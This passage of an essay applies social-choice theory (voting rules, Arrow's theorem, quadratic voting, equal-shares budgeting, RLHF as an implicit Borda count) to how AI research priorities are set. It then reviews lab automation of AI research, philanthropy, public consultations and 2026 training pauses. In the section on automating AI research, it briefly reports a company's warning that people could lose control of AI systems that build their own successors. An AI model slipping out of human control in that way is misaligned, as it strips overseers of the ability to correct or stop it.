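| 35 | Services | Coordination | Fusion |
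| 25 | Coordination | Services | Fusion |

Any of the three goals can win, depending on which common voting rule the funder uses.

### Four ways to count the same rankings

**Plurality** counts only first choices. Fusion wins with 40, even though the other 60 people rank it last.

**A runoff** eliminates coordination, the goal with the fewest first choices, and transfers its 25 votes to those voters' second choice. Services then beats fusion 60 to 40.

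**The Borda count** gives a goal two points for each first place and one for each second place. Coordination gets 125 points, services 95 and fusion 80.

**Pairwise majority** compares the goals two at a time. Coordination beats fusion by 60 to 40 and services by 65 to 35, so it wins here too.

Plurality does worst in this example because it picks the goal that a majority likes least. The runoff isn't much better, since it drops a goal that would have beaten either of the others. But only 25 people put coordination first, so the other two rules may have picked a compromise that excites hardly anyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over ones people either love or hate.

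People can also gain by misstating their rankings. In the runoff, eight of fusion's supporters could pretend to like coordination best. Fusion would then have 32 first choices, coordination 33 and services 35, so fusion would drop out and coordination would beat services. The eight would get their second choice instead of their last. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of dishonesty.

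Whoever writes the list of goals can influence the result too. Suppose the organiser splits public services into benefits offices and courts, and everyone ranks benefits offices just above courts. With four goals, first place is worth three points, second place two and third place one. Benefits offices now win the Borda count by 195 points to coordination's 190, although nobody has changed their mind. Under this rule, an agency that wants its field to win has a reason to split it into two goals. Pairwise majority avoids the problem here, because 65 people still prefer coordination to either kind of service.

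### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority has a problem of its own. Suppose the 100 people had these rankings instead:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Fusion | Coordination | Services |
| 33 | Coordination | Services | Fusion |
| 32 | Services | Fusion | Coordination |

Now 67 people prefer fusion to coordination, 68 prefer coordination to services, and 65 prefer services to fusion. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If officials held two votes in a row, they could choose the winner by setting the order, because the goal saved for last would always win. For example, if the first vote were between fusion and coordination, fusion would win and then lose to services.

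In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a collective ranking without trouble of this kind. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking of all the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
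3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

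Pairwise majority fails the second condition because of the circle. The Borda count fails the fifth. In the first example, suppose the 35 supporters of services moved coordination from second place to last. Services would overtake coordination by 95 points to 90, although nobody had changed their mind about which of those two was better. (It would be a poor tactic, because fusion would rise to 115 points and win.)

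The theorem rules out a rule that works for every possible set of preferences, but some groups' preferences don't go in a circle. In the first example, pairwise majority gives a clear ranking of coordination, services and fusion because the goals fit on a line, with fusion at one end, services at the other and coordination between them. Everyone likes a goal less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters with preferences like this never produce a circle, and that the middle voter's favourite wins. Here the number of voters is even, but the 50th and 51st people along the line both favour coordination, so the result is the same.

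Some evidence suggests that discussion moves people's preferences closer to this pattern, which is a reason to deliberate before voting. But real goals differ in cost, danger and who benefits, so people may not agree on a single scale for ordering them.

The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. If people grade each goal as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, a rule that compares each goal's median grade can meet versions of all five conditions. However, the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone, and the high ratings from Chinese respondents in the seven-country survey suggest they may not.

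Some political theorists have concluded from Arrow's work that the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That seems too strong to me, because a group can still use a sensible rule if it gives up one of Arrow's conditions. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax the fifth one.

### What rankings hide

A ranking doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the first example, 60 people prefer services to fusion, but they may find the two almost equally good, while the other 40 want fusion badly. Arrow left out this information on purpose because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person feels can escape the theorem only if the measurements are comparable between people.

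Posner and Weyl's *Voting Squared* (2015) proposes quadratic voting as a way to protect minorities who care a lot about an issue. Each person gets a stock of "voice credits" to spend across many decisions, and casting *v* votes on one decision uses *v*² credits. One vote uses one credit, two use four, and three use nine.

Suppose a decision matters to someone by an amount *u*, and *k* depends on how likely one vote is to change the result. She gains most by choosing the *v* that maximises

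*kuv* − *v*²

which is *v* = *ku*/2. If everyone has the same *k*, a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, and the side with more at stake in total wins. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, show that only a quadratic price has this property. If the price per vote were constant, the person who cared most would buy the election. If it rose extremely steeply, everyone would buy one vote, as in an ordinary election.

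Here is how quadratic voting could turn out between fusion and services. Except in the second row, everyone cares equally:

| Situation | Votes for fusion | Votes for services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys one vote | 40 | 60 |
| Fusion's supporters care three times as much | 120 | 60 |
| Votes cost money and three fusion supporters are rich | 67 | 60 |
| Six fusion supporters collude | 70 | 60 |
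| 21 services supporters stay at home | 40 | 39 |

The second row shows the method working as intended, but in the other rows where fusion wins, it wins for a bad reason.

If a dollar matters a tenth as much to a rich person as to someone who cares equally about the issue, the rich person will buy ten votes for $100 while the other buys one for $1. Giving everyone the same number of voice credits removes this advantage. But credits show how much people care about a decision only when they can be saved for other decisions. If the only vote were between fusion and services, everyone would spend all their credits on it, and services would win by the same margin as in an ordinary election. Someone with many urgent needs also has to divide her credits among several decisions, so she has less influence over each than someone who cares about only one.

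The colluders gain their advantage by counting the benefit to each other. Each of the six buys six votes for 36 credits, instead of the one vote each would have bought alone. Fake accounts make this easier, because ten votes cost 100 credits from one account but only ten credits in total if ten accounts buy one each.

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates that as few as three to seven people with extreme views could distort a vote in an electorate as large as California's if nobody suspected them. But each member of the group would be tempted to let the others pay for the votes. In the case he calculates, a group would need nearly 100 members for none of them to gain by doing so, and he thinks the authorities would probably notice a group that large. These results are approximations rather than full proofs, and Weyl helped develop quadratic voting.

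Low turnout on one side can distort any vote, and under quadratic voting, people who overestimate their influence also buy too many votes. Weyl finds that the resulting losses are usually smaller than those from ordinary voting. Even so, Lalley and Weyl advise against using the method for high-stakes political decisions until people have tried it more on a small scale.

### The largest total, or priority for the worst off?

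Even perfect information about how much people would benefit doesn't settle which goal to choose. Suppose each person in the first example would benefit by these amounts, on a scale that allows comparisons between people:

| Goal | Each of the 40 fusion supporters | Each of the 35 services supporters | Each of the 25 coordination supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 10 | 1 | 2 | 485 |
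| Coordination | 3 | 5 | 6 | 445 |
| Services | 2 | 6 | 5 | 415 |

A utilitarian would choose fusion because it has the largest total. Someone who wanted to maximize the smallest gain would choose coordination, which gives everyone at least 3. This second rule is rather extreme, since someone following it would still choose coordination if fusion gave each of its supporters 1,000 instead of 10.

A less extreme option is to count everyone's benefit but give more weight to each person's first few points. For example, a funder could add up the square roots of the benefits. Coordination would then score 209, services 198 and fusion 197. If fusion's supporters stood to gain 1,000 each, fusion would score highest. The funder still has to decide how quickly the weight should fall, which is a moral choice that can't be settled by surveying benefits.

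The people who gain least from a project may not be the worst off in life. If the 35 people who want better services were much poorer than everyone else, giving priority to the worst off could mean choosing services, because services would help them most.

Surveys often collect too little information for any of these rules. If each person compares two options once and the group splits evenly, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or the two halves may strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough to distinguish these cases. Adding a second comparison would be an inexpensive way to improve a poll about goals.

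### Sharing a budget

A funder can pursue several goals at once, because an agenda is a budget that can be divided among them. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six back two fusion projects, A and B, which cost 50 each. The other four back C, a system for benefits offices that costs 40.

If the funder simply counts votes, A and B get six each and C gets four. The funder then spends its whole budget on A and B, and four of the ten voters get nothing they voted for.

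The method of equal shares divides the money among the voters first. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) credits its use for budgets to Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2021). In the simplest version, it works like this:

1. Each voter gets an equal share of the budget, here 10.
2. For each project, the funder checks whether its supporters have enough money between them. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who can't afford a full share pays whatever she has left.
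3. The funder buys the project with the lowest full share and takes the money from its supporters.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no group can afford another project.

*Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) defines the full share *ρ* as the amount that solves

Σ min(*b*ᵢ, *ρ*) = cost of the project

where *b*ᵢ is the money that supporter *i* has left and the sum covers all the project's supporters. In the example:

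| Round | Money held by the six | Money held by the four | Full share for each project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | A 8.33, B 8.33, C 10 | A and B tie, and the funder picks A |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | B unaffordable, C 10 | The funder buys C |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | B unaffordable | The funder stops with 10 unspent |

The six voters get a project worth 50 and the four get one worth 40, which is close to their shares of the electorate. Equal shares gives each camp its own project, whereas bridging scores favor projects that both camps accept. Equal shares therefore suits voters who want different things and don't object to each other's projects. It works less well if the four think A is dangerous, because they can't vote against it.

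The Swiss town of Aarau used the method to fund 17 projects, ten more than counting votes would have funded, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024). The paper also reports that equal shares is likely to drop one of the four most popular projects. A utilitarian could object to this. In the example, funding A and B gives six people two projects each, for a total of 12, while funding A and C gives ten people one each, for a total of 10.

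Small changes in cost can also have large effects. If C cost 41, its four supporters couldn't afford it, and the funder would buy A and leave half the budget unspent. In practice, funders nearly always need an extra step to spend the rest. If they spent it on the most popular remaining project, they would buy B, and C's supporters would again get nothing because C was one unit too expensive. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that allows limited overspending to avoid such results. The paper also studies a version that can fund part of a project, which might suit research better than a bridge.

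Several AI projects may need the same general-purpose model, a complication that towns rarely face. Suppose 20 of each project's cost is for a model that all three could share. The funder could buy the model once for 20, then spend 30 more on A, 30 on B and 20 on C, funding all three for exactly 100. Neither of the rules above would select all three, because both treat each project's cost as separate.

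### Social choice in AI alignment

Social choice is the study of how to combine people's preferences or judgements. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use it when people disagree about how an AI model should behave. Many developers train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a scoring system, called a reward model, to their choices. The developer then trains the AI model to produce answers that score well. When people disagree, the reward model combines their views even if no one has chosen a rule for doing so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this process to a hidden ballot box.

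The hidden rule is close to the Borda count, although most of the people comparing answers would not know that a voting rule was involved. The usual training method adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted rate of beating a randomly chosen rival matches its actual rate. With enough data and no limits on the scores, answers with higher win rates therefore get higher scores. In the first example, coordination beats fusion 60% of the time and services 65% of the time, an average of 62.5%. The averages for services and fusion are 47.5% and 40%. These averages are the Borda scores of 125, 95 and 80, each divided by 200. A reward model trained on these people's comparisons would therefore favour coordination.

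Like the Borda count, reward models can be skewed by near-copies of an option, and language models produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded groups. Someone still has to decide how similar two answers are, just as a pollster has to decide whether benefits offices and courts are one goal or two. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research in this area uses no measure of how similar the options are.

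Because real reward models can't score every answer independently, a model may score one answer below another even though everyone who compared the two preferred the first. Every standard voting rule avoids this mistake.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing the rule openly. For example, a jury could rank several answers, and the developer could use a published voting rule to combine the rankings before training the reward model. Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use the single score. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority comparison. In the second example, where the preferences form a circle, that mix is 36% fusion, 30% coordination and 34% services.

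When one goal beats every other, as coordination does in the first example, the method puts 100% on it. A funder who used those percentages as budget shares would then give the whole budget to a goal that only a quarter of the people put first, so equal shares seems a better starting point for an agenda.

Conitzer and colleagues say that social choice could also help determine "which systems we build in the first place", but they don't report anyone using it this way. Halpern and colleagues' survey, published two years later, is mainly about feedback on models' answers and doesn't describe such a case either. The closest examples in AI are Anthropic's constitution for a model's behaviour, which it built from bridging scores, and Google DeepMind's experiment in which AI agents divided a budget among policy priorities. A laboratory or funder may have used one of these rules to set its research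 priorities without saying so publicly. Officials chose the Genesis Mission's published list of goals.

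## Who decides now, and does public input change the decision?

No AI laboratory has said that it uses a voting rule to choose its research goals. Executives and researchers choose the goals, within limits set by customers, investors and governments. Public input influences these choices only if it leads executives and researchers to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose a company polls the public on ten changes to its plans and then makes the six that a majority supports. If it had already decided to make five of those six and no others, the poll changed one decision, although the company can truthfully say that it made six changes that most respondents supported.

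### The goal of automating AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to develop better AI. In a livestream, Sam Altman announced OpenAI's targets: an assistant as good as a research intern by September 2026, and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). By the spring of 2026, building an automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years, according to Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. In September OpenAI said it had achieved the intern goal, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

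OpenAI argues that automated research would make advanced intelligence cheaper, so people worldwide could benefit. An automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, expects large benefits for science and healthcare but also warns that people could lose control of systems that build their own successors. It describes the automation of AI research mostly as a trend the company is part of. Neither company explains how it weighed automating research against other goals, such as better models for running power grids.

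People still choose the research problems at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a very small fraction of its agents' output. Anthropic says that people set the goals and Claude increasingly works out the methods, but that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

Who decides may change. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to make a mistake, and had its models suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

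In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic got the figure by collecting about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorting them into categories. Claude then studied how people did the tasks, and another copy of Claude rated how automated they were.

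A company that has its own model grade that model's contribution should expect doubts about the exact percentage. METR, an outside organisation, had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It points out that surveys like the one Anthropic gave its staff rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also thinks the company overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

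The more serious objection is that the goal itself is dangerous. OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety work. The company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training, so this figure probably understates the effort.

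OpenAI also says that whether and how to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices". But it had announced its target almost a year earlier, and it hasn't changed the deadline. None of the polls discussed earlier asked whether companies should automate AI research. Hoping that AI will cure diseases doesn't imply approval of automating AI research, since people might prefer a company to work on the diseases directly.

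### How profit steers invention

Automated research is also attractive commercially, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive. The economist Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change explains how such facts affect what companies invent. In his 2002 model, inventors choose between technologies for two groups of workers. The profit from inventing for group *H*, relative to group *L*, is

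*V*_H / *V*_L = (*p*_H / *p*_L)^(1/*β*) × (*H* / *L*)

Here *p*_H and *p*_L are the prices of what the two groups produce, *H* and *L* are the sizes of the groups, and *β*, between 0 and 1, describes how much of production depends on labour. The formula contains two effects. Higher prices make it more profitable to improve a scarce group's work, and a larger group offers more customers for the same invention.

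These effects can work against each other. If the number of programmers doubles, the market for programming tools grows, but programming gets cheaper, so each improvement is worth less. The result depends on *σ*, which measures how easily the economy can use one group's work in place of the other's. If existing technology stays the same, doubling the number of programmers (group *H*) multiplies the relative profit from inventing for them by 2^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*). That profit rises by 41% when *σ* is 2 and falls by half when *σ* is 0.5.

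The theory fits the finding that start-ups clustered around computing and business analysis, which have many well-paid workers whose employers buy software. It also explains why markets can neglect a popular goal. A market's size depends on how much buyers can spend, so millions of people waiting for benefits decisions are a small market if their government has no money for better software.

Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to steer AI toward tools that help workers do more, such as one that lets an electrician diagnose faults that used to require a specialist. One of their proposals is to tax labour and equipment more equally. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $55,000. If taxes add 25% to the clerk's cost and 5% to the system's, the employer pays $62,500 for the clerk or $57,750 for the system, and chooses the system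 even though it costs more before tax. If taxes add 15% to both, the clerk costs $57,500 and the system $63,250, so the clerk is cheaper. The 25% and 5% rates are close to what Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated for the United States in 2020.

The three economists also want public money for tools that help workers, but officials may struggle to recognise such tools. The same coding assistant could lead one company to hire more programmers and another to dismiss half of them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about regulation, citing Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information they need. Equal taxes avoid most of this problem because nobody has to decide which tools are good for workers. But such taxes could also slow automation that the public would welcome, such as software that makes electricity cheaper.

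### Where philanthropy and public money go

Philanthropies and governments can pay for work that markets neglect. The largest new philanthropy in AI is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025, it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

The OpenAI Foundation's three initial priorities are life sciences and curing diseases, "AI resilience", and civil society. AI resilience includes work such as making models safer and preparing for biological threats. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and resilience in October 2025 but gave no time frame. In March 2026 the foundation promised at least $1 billion within a year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports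 that the foundation approved that much in eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars by December.

| Source of money | Sum | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's customers | About $50 billion a year, at November 2026's rate | Whatever they buy |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion in federal commitments | 33 challenges, from health to nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion approved in eight months of 2026 | Mainly health, AI resilience and civil society |

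The sums cover different periods, but customers clearly spend far more than the other two. The foundation also depends on the market, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI. If the company stopped selling what customers want, the foundation would have much less to give away.

Public funding and the foundation's funding overlap on health but differ elsewhere. The Genesis Mission supports fusion, the electricity grid and weapons, while the foundation gives money to local charities. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 of them (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The charities can choose any AI tool or none, so the grants give communities some control. The grants equal about 5% of the $1 billion.

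Health is where the OpenAI Foundation overlaps most with public opinion, since Americans rank curing disease first among their hopes for AI. But Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation's chair attributed the choice to opportunities for AI in areas such as Alzheimer's research and public health datasets. The foundation pledged money for health in October 2025, a month before Anthropic's large survey began. Its leaders could have read earlier polls, but they could just as easily have chosen health without them.

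In 2025, an advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta recommended much larger resources for the foundation's nonprofit predecessor and extensive consultation with communities. Grants have since grown far beyond 2024's $7.6 million. However, the board's advice wasn't binding, and OpenAI was negotiating with regulators at the same time over how much control the nonprofit would keep. Regulators, unlike the board, could block the company's restructuring, so they probably had more to do with the increase.

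### What governments did with public comments

Governments sometimes ask for the public's views directly. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three public consultations on AI:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A plan for ethical AI |
| Open for comments | Nine weeks in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | About a week in 2024 |
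| Comments | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% |
| Specific change that officials linked to comments | A temporary expert group | None | None |

Australia received the most comments per person, about one for every 50,000 people. The United States got about one for every million. The individuals who replied were unusual, because they had to find the consultation and understand it. The American government asked nine main questions with 52 parts, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry didn't attach its draft to its call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

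Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. The consultation coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme that sent people false welfare debt notices. Aaronson and Moreno suggest the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

The ministry in Colombia said comments had improved its plan, but it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no changes marked. Officials had time to make small edits, but hardly enough to seriously reconsider the plan. The American agency said it had listened to people's concerns but didn't explain how they affected its report. Many anonymous commenters had wanted AI models to stay open, and the report advised against restricting them for the time being. The comments may have influenced that advice, or officials may have already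 held that view.

Australia's government explained which concerns had led to which actions, and it set up the expert group after respondents asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems slightly harsh on Australia, though the group was temporary and officials might have created one anyway. The respondents who asked for it included the software company Salesforce and an insurance industry body, so even if comments influenced the decision, they may not have been those of ordinary citizens.

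All three consultations were about risks and rules. They included no question about what the government should use AI for, such as whether to prefer faster benefits decisions to a new weapons system.

### What companies say their surveys changed

Companies' claims about their own surveys are easiest to check when the result is a published text. Outsiders can compare versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and see that the wording changed after the company's collective alignment exercise, and they can find the disability principle that Anthropic added to its constitution. But they can't see what either company would have written without public input. Since the public mostly agreed with OpenAI's existing rules, any influence could be visible only where people disagreed with them.

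Claims about spending are harder to check. The OpenAI Foundation says that lessons from its 2025 fund and feedback from communities shaped the 2026 fund's three priorities: community services, arts and culture, and journalism. This is plausible, since charities know what their communities need, but readers can't tell whether the feedback changed anything without seeing it and the foundation's earlier plans.

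Anthropic says it is researching how the public can help direct the changes that AI brings. It has published the results of its interviews and its American survey, but publishing them doesn't show that it acted on what people want. A company could show that the public influenced its decisions much more convincingly by announcing its plans before a survey, then publishing what it changed, what it refused to change and why. The evidence would be stronger if some of the changes were expensive, because a company that follows the public only when this costs nothing is probably doing what it already wanted to do.

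### Why companies paused and asked for a slower pace

AI companies made some expensive changes in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, and the heads of several companies called for slower development. Most Americans had wanted more caution for some time, but that alone doesn't show that public opinion influenced the companies.

The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to pause some training. Most voters in the December 2025 Fox News survey already preferred careful development, but OpenAI kept training. On 20 July 2026, after discovering the attack, the company temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and monitoring. These measures addressed weaknesses the attack exposed, and OpenAI gives the attack as the reason for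 them. Public opinion may have made the company more afraid of a second attack, but there is no sign that it led to the pause.

Coxon resigned in September, so staff pressure from his resignation can't explain the July pause, but it could have influenced the appeals that followed. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. But Anthropic had released a legislative proposal on testing advanced models before the July attack, and *When AI builds itself* had already said that the ability to slow or pause AI development would be good for the world. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei wrote and how urgent he sounded, but not the basic position.

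In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify. It argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. The essay was more cautious than some news coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, says the company urged an industry-wide pause.

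Anthropic would lose a lot if governments took its advice and imposed a slowdown, so its warning is unlikely to be only advertising. But a sceptic could see it as advertising because it makes the product sound powerful to investors, and Nolan notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic also wouldn't have to act on its conditional promise until rivals agreed.

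The companies also disagreed about who should set the pace. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would set it safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, although in polls that month most Americans, including most Republicans, said AI was developing too fast.

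In May, two-thirds of Americans thought the U.S. government's policies would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). But the government can act quickly when it sees a threat to national security. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. The order changed who could use Anthropic's products far more directly than any survey has.

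Public opinion more plausibly has some influence over what companies disclose. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both said the public needed to know more about automated research, and both published figures they could have kept secret. But they were also trying to reassure regulators and repair their reputations, so even this influence is uncertain.

A slowdown also doesn't settle how companies should use their computing power. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how to use computing power freed by new controls,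 a decision its researchers made themselves in August.
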